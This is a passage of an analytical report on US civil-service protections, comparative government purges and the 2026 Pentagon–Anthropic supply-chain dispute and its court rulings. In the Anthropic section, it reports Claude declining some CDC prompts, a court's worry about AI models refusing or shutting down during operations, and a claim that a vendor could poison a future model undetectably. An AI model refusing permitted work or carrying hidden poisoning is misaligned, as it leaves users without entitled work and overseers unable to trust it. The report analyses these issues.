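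Cost overruns were larger by about 1 percent of a contract's initial value when the contracting officer and the president belonged to different parties. On a $1 million contract, that is about $11,000, or about 6 percent of the average overrun of $186,000. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021) gave this share as 8 percent in an earlier draft.

| Type of contract | Average overrun | Reduction when officer and president share a party |
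|---|---|---|
| All contracts | 18.6% | 1.1 points |
| Under $25,000 | 11.6% | 0.4 points (could be chance) |
| $25,000 or more | 28.2% | 1.8 points |
| More predictable costs | 8.0% | 0.8 points |
| Less predictable costs | 29.0% | 1.3 points |

The researchers argue that mismatch costs most on complex contracts, where an officer's effort matters most. The comparison of large and small contracts supports this. The comparison by predictability is less clear, because the reduction is a tenth of the average overrun on predictable contracts but less than a twentieth on unpredictable ones. Mismatch also lengthened delays, but only on contracts that agencies expected to last about five months or more.

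The effect was about as large for Republicans under Barack Obama as for Democrats under Trump, so it does not depend on hostility to one president. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that officers whose party differed from the president's got harder contracts or had weaker prospects of promotion. They suspect that low morale explains the effect. In more than five million responses to a federal staff survey, employees in groups with many Democrats reported more effort and more attachment to their agency's mission under Democratic presidents. But the survey did not record party, so the researchers estimated it from each person's sex, minority status and department.

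The same survey links political agreement with more trust in supervisors and more useful feedback from them. Part of the problem may therefore be how leaders treat staff they distrust, and making those staff easier to fire would not fix that.

The study's main weakness as an argument for at-will status is that the officers kept their job protections throughout, so it measures the effects of mismatch but not of removing those protections. If low morale causes the overruns, a threat of dismissal might make officers work harder or lower their morale further. A president could instead replace them with supporters, but the mismatch would return when the other party won. The data also leave out the Defense Department, the government's biggest buyer. The study does not show that these officers resisted anything, because a cost overrun is not disobedience.

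### What replacing staff costs

Any gain from political agreement has to be weighed against the skills lost when people leave. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) also studied US federal purchasing, but looked at the competence of whole offices. Because good offices may attract easier work, the study used the deaths of certain employees, which change an office's skills for reasons unrelated to its contracts. It found that greater competence significantly reduced delays, overruns and renegotiations, and that cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the benefit. Deaths are an imperfect measure of lost skill because they can also disrupt an office through grief or an unfilled post. Still, a leader who replaces an experienced team with a more loyal one could easily lose more than the 1 percent at stake in the mismatch study.

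Mayors in Brazil control municipal schools, and Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) found that headmasters and teachers turned over much faster after a new party took office. The published version, *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), compared towns where a party narrowly won with towns where it narrowly lost. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be alike.

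Test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower where a new party had won. That would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Scores showed no such drop in schools in the same towns that were outside the mayor's control, so general upheaval in the town cannot easily explain it. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), a replication, reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

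The change went well beyond schools. In a companion paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party. Much of the hiring happened within a few months.

The Brazilian study cannot fully separate the effects of new staff from those of new education policies, because a new party brings both. It also measures the effects of actually replacing staff, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a government makes officials at-will but dismisses very few, as the US government appears to have done so far with Schedule Policy/Career.

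### Patronage, exams and appointees

Historical studies can compare patronage with merit systems. *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), by Guo Xu, who also worked on the procurement study, examines governors of British colonies from 1854 to 1966. Governors with personal ties to the minister in London got better-paid posts but raised less revenue and invested less. These gaps disappeared after Britain abolished patronage appointments. The design is strong because Xu could follow the same governor as ministers changed, but the study is about favoritism in promotion, not protection from dismissal.

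Two studies of the Pendleton Act found different effects on performance. *Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2024) used the act's gradual extension to post offices in different cities. Post offices made fewer delivery errors and became more productive once the act covered them, especially in election years, when it reduced staff turnover. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2024) studied customs districts, which the act at first covered only if they had at least 50 employees. The act brought in employees with better professional backgrounds and reduced turnover, but the districts did not collect revenue more cost-effectively. They also hired more people into jobs that the exams did not cover.

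Because the Pendleton Act left most dismissals to managers, both studies are better evidence about merit hiring than about the appeals that Schedule Policy/Career removes. The gains in the post offices were largest when turnover fell, which defenders of appeals can cite. If managers use at-will status to replace many employees after an election, merit hiring may not preserve those gains.

Critics of the schedule also cite research on political appointees. In a comment to OPM, the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund (2025) quoted a finding that programs run by appointees, and agencies with many of them, perform worse "on a diverse set of metrics". David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), a well-known example of this research, used the George W. Bush administration's own ratings of federal programs and found that those under politically appointed bureau chiefs scored lower than those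 under career chiefs. Career chiefs had more experience in their bureaus and stayed longer, and both were associated with better scores. But presidents do not assign appointees at random and may send them to programs that are already in trouble or hard to run.

More appointees may also affect how agencies spend money. Spenkuch and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis, which found that more politicized agencies used noncompetitive purchasing procedures more often.

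OPM answers that people in the new schedule remain career staff. If they keep their jobs when presidents change, research on short-term appointees has little bearing on them. That research would become more relevant if presidents began replacing them after each election, since Lewis's explanation depends on experience and length of service.

### OPM's forecast and the departures of 2025

In its 2026 rule, OPM predicted that 7.3 percent of the senior staff placed in the schedule would leave voluntarily, or about 3,300 of an assumed 45,000. It based that rate on departures at the same grades from 2015 to 2024, so it in effect assumed that losing protection would drive out almost nobody who would otherwise have stayed.

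To support that assumption, OPM cited a Congressional Budget Office analysis in which three quarters of federal employees valued dismissal procedures at less than 5 percent of their salary. The remaining quarter valued them at 5 percent or more, which is about $9,500 a year for someone in the middle of the GS-15 pay range in Washington. The analysis also covers the whole workforce, most of whom have little reason to fear a political dismissal, while officials who advise on disputed policies have more.

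OPM estimated that easier dismissal would save $13.2 million a year, nearly all of it in staff time spent on dismissals and appeals. OPM based the estimate on 112 dismissals a year, the number it would expect among these employees under the old rules. If dismissals stayed that low, any improvement in performance would have to come mostly from employees who worked better because they could be fired. OPM expects some improvement of this kind, but the mismatch study does not directly support that expectation.

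Federal employees see little poor performance to correct among their colleagues. In OPM's 2024 staff survey, 83 percent said that people in their unit produced high-quality work always or most of the time, 13 percent said "sometimes" and 3 percent said "rarely" or "never". OPM considers the "sometimes", "rarely" and "never" responses a cause for concern. Employees may rate their colleagues too generously, and the figures do not report policy staff separately.

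Far more people left the government in 2025 than OPM's forecast would suggest, but reclassification did not directly cause the departures, because no job had yet moved into the schedule. *The Trump Administration and the US Federal Government Workforce, One Year in* (Baehler, 2026) reports OPM figures showing that 322,000 people left and 102,000 joined after Trump took office. The workforce shrank by about a tenth. OPM classed only 24,000 of the departures as involuntary.

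That label understates the pressure on staff. Between 150,000 and 200,000 people accepted an offer to resign in return for months of paid leave, and many said they did so because they feared layoffs or forced relocation. Some also lost health insurance or could not find out whether they were still employed. The cuts were proportionally largest at agencies the administration disliked. The US Agency for International Development lost 92 percent of its staff and the National Endowment for the Humanities 73 percent, while the Department of Homeland Security lost only 1 percent.

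Baehler is a strong critic of the administration, but some of the best evidence of damage comes from agencies that reversed their own decisions. These agencies had evidently dismissed people without knowing which ones they needed. The Education Department's civil rights office recalled 200 employees in December 2025 because complaints were piling up. By November 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had collected news reports of more than 25,000 firings that agencies then tried to undo.

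Baehler's policy brief *Safeguarding the US Federal Government Workforce* reports that some National Weather Service offices have vacancy rates of 38 to 42 percent for meteorologists, and that the Justice Department has seen a steep drop in applications for lawyers' jobs. Both show reduced capacity, but they reflect budget cuts, layoffs and public attacks on civil servants as well as weaker job security. A later study of Schedule Policy/Career would have to separate these causes and allow for normal turnover, since senior career officials tend to leave in larger numbers in a new president's first year.

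### Whether officials still speak up

In 2024, under Biden, OPM warned that Schedule F would make employees less willing to give objective analysis and frank views. In 2026, under Trump, OPM called that fear speculative and argued that under the new rule officials can still challenge a plan before carrying it out.

OPM's main evidence was a 2014 study by Kim and Kellough, who surveyed state personnel directors in six states where some or all employees were at-will. Only about one director in seven thought at-will employment discouraged employees from speaking up, and most thought it did not. Democratic state attorneys general had pointed OPM to a 2006 study of Florida, done soon after the state made most of its managers at-will. Some managers there thought people had become less willing to speak out, and others disagreed. OPM preferred the 2014 study because it was larger, covered more states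 and quantified the effect.

Those are sensible reasons to prefer one survey to another, but personnel directors are badly placed to notice when employees stay silent, because those who decide not to report a problem do not usually tell the personnel office. Directors may also be reluctant to criticize a system they run. The Florida study at least included managers who had just lost protection, though it could not show how many felt less free to speak.

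OPM also cited its 2024 staff survey, in which 72 percent of employees said they could report a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal. Most of those employees still had full protection, so their answers are a useful baseline for measuring later changes but cannot show how people behave without appeal rights. A 2011 MSPB finding that employees were more willing to report wrongdoing by a political appointee than by their own supervisor has the same limitation, because an appointee who can arrange an unexplained dismissal is more dangerous to report.

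Critics' main reply is that staff in the schedule will have no independent review of a political dismissal, but this argument provides no measure of candor either. *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce*, from the Partnership for Public Service, is one example of this reply.

Government employees may become less candid before anyone loses formal protection. In 2025, the Justice Department fired Erez Reuveni, one of its lawyers, after he admitted to a judge that he was frustrated because he could not get important information about the case he was arguing. According to Baehler, Attorney General Pam Bondi took his answers as a failure of "zealous advocacy". Lawyers have a duty to be honest with judges, so colleagues who heard about the firing could reasonably conclude that honest answers were risky. If federal lawyers have since become more guarded, researchers will struggle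 to separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of firings like this one.

### Which findings apply to senior policy staff

The procurement result probably applies best to the jobs in the June 2026 order. Some of them involve purchasing and budgets, and people who write policy have at least as much reason as a purchasing officer to care about a president's goals. In the staff survey, the link between political agreement and morale was somewhat stronger for supervisors than for others, though the difference could be due to chance. Supporters of control can therefore fairly argue that political mismatch harms policy work, perhaps more than it harms purchasing. These studies did not measure this harm, because a policy memo has no equivalent of a cost overrun.

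Presidents also have some influence over senior career jobs already, and the top of the career service shifts a little toward their party even with full protection. Spenkuch and colleagues found that newly hired career executives were 5.7 percent more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president, and 10.1 percent more likely to be Republicans under a Republican one. Part of this shift may come from applicants avoiding presidents they dislike.

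The size of the Brazilian effect does not carry over to policy work, because teaching a class and drafting a regulation have little in common. The same cause might still apply, since senior officials know how earlier programs failed and whom to call in other agencies, and a new hire needs time to learn this. The evidence from post offices and customs districts is weaker here because it comes from routine work with easily counted results.

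Supporters of at-will status care most about obedience, but these studies provide less evidence on it than on any other outcome. Research on the Reagan years describes how protected staff behaved, so it cannot show what they would have done without protection. Trump's first-term appointees sometimes blocked him even though he could fire them at will, but the threat of dismissal may work better on career officials, who have more to lose.

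The threat of dismissal may also suppress open objections more than hidden obstruction. That would be harmful because much of the work of senior policy staff is giving advice, so candor matters more at their level than anywhere else in government. The best evidence of this effect so far comes from personnel directors' opinions about state employees, most of whom do quite different work.

The June 2026 order has made a better test possible. Agencies chose jobs for the schedule very unevenly, so some officials lost their protections while colleagues with similar duties in other departments kept theirs. Researchers could compare how often the two groups resign, file written objections or report wrongdoing, before and after the order. They would need agencies to release the records and would have to account for the possibility that the leaders most eager to use the schedule also treated their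 staff differently in other ways.

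## The Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026: an AI vendor that refused

The people removed in the earlier cases worked for the state. In 2026 the Trump administration made similar accusations against a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, which would not let the military use its product for two purposes. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write text and software, and can carry out tasks on their own when given tools.

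This was a vendor refusal, in which a company would not license its system for certain government uses. In a model refusal, the AI system itself declines a user's instruction. Claude had sometimes declined requests from government users, and an appeals court later counted this against Anthropic. But Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down because the company rejected a contract term.

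### The contract and the two exclusions

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help spread AI through the department. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for the Defense Department.

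Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and strike it without a person's approval. Both exclusions were in force when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. They existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

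In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

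Under such a term, the supplier cannot limit the military's use of a system beyond what the law requires, even where it thinks the law is out of date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the law was out of date on surveillance, because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers had not considered. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause.

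Amodei presented these as judgments about how the models behave. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its objection was partly moral. The Pentagon could test a claim about reliability, but testing could not settle the moral disagreement.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording from December 4 to March 4. Lin describes the private talks as respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Meanwhile the argument became public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed those limits with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

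The two men met on February 24. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would ever have a veto over it.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's product from some or all government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

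### The two posts and the designations

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted a statement accusing the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and telling the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to answer airline customers' questions.

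Many agencies obeyed at once. OPM immediately blocked access to Claude. The State Department sent staff a message telling them to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

The Pentagon wrote its formal justification after the posts. Michael's four-page memo is dated March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations as the company insisted on its terms, sought a role in approving operations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on the morning of March 4, he wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

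### The argument over a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at AFPI, which published Sherk's interviews, makes the argument more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier should not become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a company's executives, officials answer to the president and the public for how they conduct a war.

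The argument resembles the case for at-will civil servants, with a supplier in place of the career official. It has more force in wartime, because even doubt about whether a contract allows an operation could cause delay. A commander also cannot quickly replace a supplier whose software is in many systems, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude.

Michael offered two pieces of evidence that Anthropic wanted such a veto. He said its leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. Later, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an ongoing operation.

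Anthropic replied that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit Claude's use case by case. It had set two exclusions in advance, and the Pentagon could accept them or buy from someone else. Before the designation, he had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about.

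A fixed exclusion is an ordinary contract term, since suppliers often sell products for some purposes and not others. The December offer makes Anthropic's position harder to defend. It was meant to loosen the terms, but an officer who had to call a company for permission during an emergency would in effect face a veto. The Pentagon therefore had a good reason to refuse the terms and find another supplier, but that did not justify stopping the aircraft maker from using Claude for its airline customers.

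### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Congress wrote the older one, section 3252 of title 10, because it feared that foreign governments and other enemies would plant flaws in military technology. The newer one, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both require the official making the decision to find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

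| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance by the statute | Required in advance, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
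| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Lin struck down the designation on August 27 | The court upheld the designation on September 25 |

Anthropic filed cases in two courts on March 9 because Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under section 4713. The company could challenge the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in an ordinary trial court.

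### Judge Lin's injunction and ruling

On March 26, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Her injunction restored the situation as it was before February 27, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

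Lin gave her main ruling on August 27 without a trial because she found no material dispute about the facts. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. She relied on the wording of the posts and on Michael's memo, in which he cited the company's statements to the press as a reason not to trust it. The two exclusions had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply-chain concern, and officials first raised one after the argument became public.

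The government argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the government's lawyers said the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the contract's terms. She took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have protected the company.

Her evidence that Anthropic's speech mattered is strong, because Hegseth and Michael both wrote about that speech. It is harder to show that the refusal alone would not have been enough. The company criticized the Pentagon publicly in the same weeks as the final negotiations, so the timing does not distinguish the effects of the two. Hegseth's ultimatum also tied the threat to the contract, since he demanded that Anthropic accept a term and did not ask it to stop speaking publicly.

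The two sides also disputed which free speech test applied. The Supreme Court has extended the *Pickering* test, which governs the fired EPA dissenters' claims, to government contractors. The test lets the government restrict their speech more than it can restrict the general public's. Lin held that it did not apply, because the administration had gone well beyond ending a contract and was punishing Anthropic to deter others. She added that the company would win even under *Pickering*, because the measures went much further than any security concern required.

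Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. According to Anthropic's undisputed evidence, the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

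By the summer, the government had stopped relying on the mid-operation threat and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude in a way that tests would miss. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, so the remaining difference was that officials did not trust Anthropic.

Lin found the claim of distrust hard to believe because Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael was still pursuing a contract the day after the designation, and officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model in April. The first example is weaker than she suggests, since the Pentagon could value Claude and still object to the limits on it, which compulsion would have removed. But it would make little sense to compel a suspected saboteur to supply software for a war.

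The Pentagon had also broken the statute's procedural rules. Its own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that milder measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after it sued, and Lin held that this violated its right to due process.

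The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, but it won on some other points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not developed it enough, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no part. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked.

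### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Anthropic did worse in Washington. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, so that exclusion stayed in force while Lin's injunction blocked the other one. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

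On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049, 2026). In an opinion that Rao joined, Katsas found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 act.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to decline certain tasks. Katsas first noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He added that the recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. He took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

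Katsas thus treated the vendor's refusal and possible refusals by the model as parts of one risk. This has some logic, because the same company writes the contract and trains the model, and its views could affect both. A model that passes every test might still refuse an order that the tests did not cover.

But there is little evidence of actual refusals. The government repeatedly cited one episode before Lin, in which Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and its technology partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Other companies' models can also refuse requests, so this risk is a reason to test any model thoroughly before relying on it in combat.

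The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Katsas concluded that "how best to balance the competing risks" is up to the president and the defense secretary (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

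Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, her dissent concerned the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, and she would have ruled for Anthropic.

Both readings of that definition are plausible. The majority can point out that the risk may come from "any person", and that someone who trains a model to decline tasks could be said to "manipulate" its design so as to "deny" its use. Congress did not require the manipulation to be secret. Against the majority's reading, the phrase "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Courts often read such a general phrase as covering only things similar to the items before it, and a restriction that a company discloses and negotiates over does not look much like sabotage.

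The choice matters to other suppliers because many products have built-in limits. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk.

### How both rulings can stand

The two rulings do not legally conflict. Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing section 3252, Trump's order or Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Lin's court is also in the Ninth Circuit, so the D.C. Circuit's view of the Constitution does not bind her. The Pentagon may therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts and the work that contractors do for it. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it for their other customers.

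The two courts disagree about motive. Lin concluded that officials were punishing criticism, whereas the majority in Washington concluded that they were responding to Anthropic's rejection of a contract term. The difference is partly in which speech each court considered. Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, while Katsas's summary of the free speech ruling mentions the company's support for AI regulation.

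Lin and Katsas also differed in how much they deferred to the Pentagon. Lin found that officials had no "articulable basis" to expect sabotage, while Katsas accepted uncertainty about how Claude would perform as a sufficient risk. The breadth of the measures also mattered, because a decision about the Pentagon's own suppliers is easier to defend than an order to agencies that have nothing to do with defense.

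The exclusion may spread further than the law requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome told contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that uses the same software for military and civilian work may find it simpler to drop Claude from both.

### Rival vendors and the removal of Claude

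OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on the day Hegseth moved against Anthropic. Because Hegseth's January directive required "any lawful use" terms in the Pentagon's AI contracts, OpenAI presumably accepted some version of them. OpenAI and the Pentagon also said they had agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both of lying about the arrangement. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, so the memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI's contract allowed.

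Hegseth had told Amodei that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But some of their employees shared those concerns. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude, within 180 days, by about September 1. Lin's injunction interrupted the removal three weeks later, but the Pentagon could still change suppliers by ordinary means, and the section 4713 designation remained in force.

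Accounts differ on how far the removal went. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government argued in the summer that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The government's statement is better evidence for the period before the September ruling.

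In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. Around the same time, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency began to deploy it. That agency is part of the Defense Department, so at least one arm of the Pentagon apparently adopted an Anthropic product weeks after Hegseth had declared the company a security risk.

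The cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. The company predicted that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. One of its partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the dispute. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

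### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for that prediction, and full rehearings are rare. The request was still pending in November.

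Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, where the earlier appeal against her injunction had been waiting for the decision in Washington. If the Ninth Circuit upheld her finding of retaliation and the D.C. Circuit kept its view, the two courts would disagree about why the Pentagon acted, which could lead the Supreme Court to step in.

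Michael had called the contract talks "very close" in March, but they had not ended the litigation by late November. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court intervenes or the Pentagon reverses its decision.

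## What the cases share and what they suggest for AI vendors that refuse

The cases differ in scale, since the Pentagon excluded one company while Turkey dismissed more than 125,000 people. But in each case, the government changed who could work for it, or on what terms, without first proving to an outside body that anyone had done something wrong. The times in the table run from the dismissal, deadline or order to the first court ruling against the government.

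| Case | Resistance alleged | Evidence for it | Legal instrument | Number affected | Review left | Time until a court ruled against it | What a successor reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule F, 2020 | Slow or unusable work, refusals, leaks | Mostly anonymous interviews with appointees | Executive order | 415 staff approved for transfer, none moved | Agency's own rules | No ruling | All of it, within three months |
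| Schedule Policy/Career, 2025–26 | The same | Mixed, strong for a few offices | Executive orders and an OPM rule | About 8,000 | Agency's own rules | No ruling by mid-November 2026 | No successor yet |
| Article II dismissals, from 2025 | Usually none stated | None offered | Notices citing the Constitution | Total unknown | Disputed between MSPB and courts | 15 months (Maurene Comey) | No successor yet |
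| Hungary, officials, 2010 | None specific | None recorded | Statute | Unknown | A lawsuit, without knowing the reason | 7 months | Dismissal powers apparently kept |
| Hungary, András Baka, 2012 | Public criticism of court reforms | Undisputed, and part of his job | Amendments ending his term | One | None at home | Over two years | Parliament elected him president in 2026 |
| Poland, senior posts, 2016 | None specific | None offered | Statute | About 1,600 posts | Severance, no reinstatement | No ruling | Nothing by August 2026 |
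| Poland, Supreme Court, 2018 | None stated | None offered | Statute | 27 of 72 judges at risk | None if the president refused an extension | 3.5 months | The same government restored the judges |
| Turkey, 2016–18 | Secret network behind a coup attempt | Strong for the attempt, weak for most individuals | Emergency decrees | 125,678 | A commission from 2017, then courts | Over four years (Hamit Pişkin) | No change of government |
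| Anthropic, 2026 | Refusing a contract term, seeking a "veto" | Refusal undisputed, veto disputed | Presidential order and two procurement statutes | One company and its partners | Two federal courts | Four weeks, for one of two designations | No successor yet |

In these nine cases, the size of the response follows the government's legal power more closely than the evidence of resistance, though nine cases are too few to establish a rule. Turkey's cabinet could issue decrees with the force of law, and it dismissed teachers and doctors along with soldiers. Baka's criticism and Anthropic's refusal are the best-documented conduct in the table, and each led to action against a single target.

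### The steps that recur

Most of the cases follow a similar course. Leaders accuse a whole group of obstruction, or expect it to obstruct them. They choose a legal tool that doesn't require proof of any individual's fault, such as an end date for all jobs at a certain rank or a list of names. The measure takes effect before a court can examine it, and the government fills the vacancies. Courts rule late, often after someone else has taken the post. The next government inherits the new power and gives it up slowly, if at all.

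Hungary in 2010 and Poland in 2015 departed from this course at the first step, since neither government recorded an official who had blocked anything. Turkey's government could cite an armed attack, but it acted against far more people than those who took part. The Justice Department gave Maurene Comey no reason for firing her, and if her account is right, its grievance was with her father. Schedule F got no further than a list of jobs because Trump lost the election. Its successor created the power to dismiss, but as far as anyone can tell, that power has not been used.

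Anthropic's case differs because Hegseth set a deadline and said what would satisfy him. The dismissed officials in the other countries got no such offer. A court also stepped in within four weeks, long before the Pentagon had to finish removing Claude.

Early rulings undo more of the harm. Poland's Supreme Court judges went back to work after an interim order, while most of the judges Hungary forced to retire never returned, even though they won their case. A large company is better placed to get an early ruling. Anthropic filed two lawsuits ten days after Trump's post, whereas K.M.C., a Hungarian official, let her deadline pass because she had been given no reason for her dismissal that she could contest.

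### Whether refusal leaves less restraint than before

A pessimist could conclude from these cases that refusal backfires because it provokes a response that leaves leaders less restrained, meaning that fewer people outside their control can stop or slow their use of power. This conclusion holds only if refusal causes the response and leaders are less restrained afterward.

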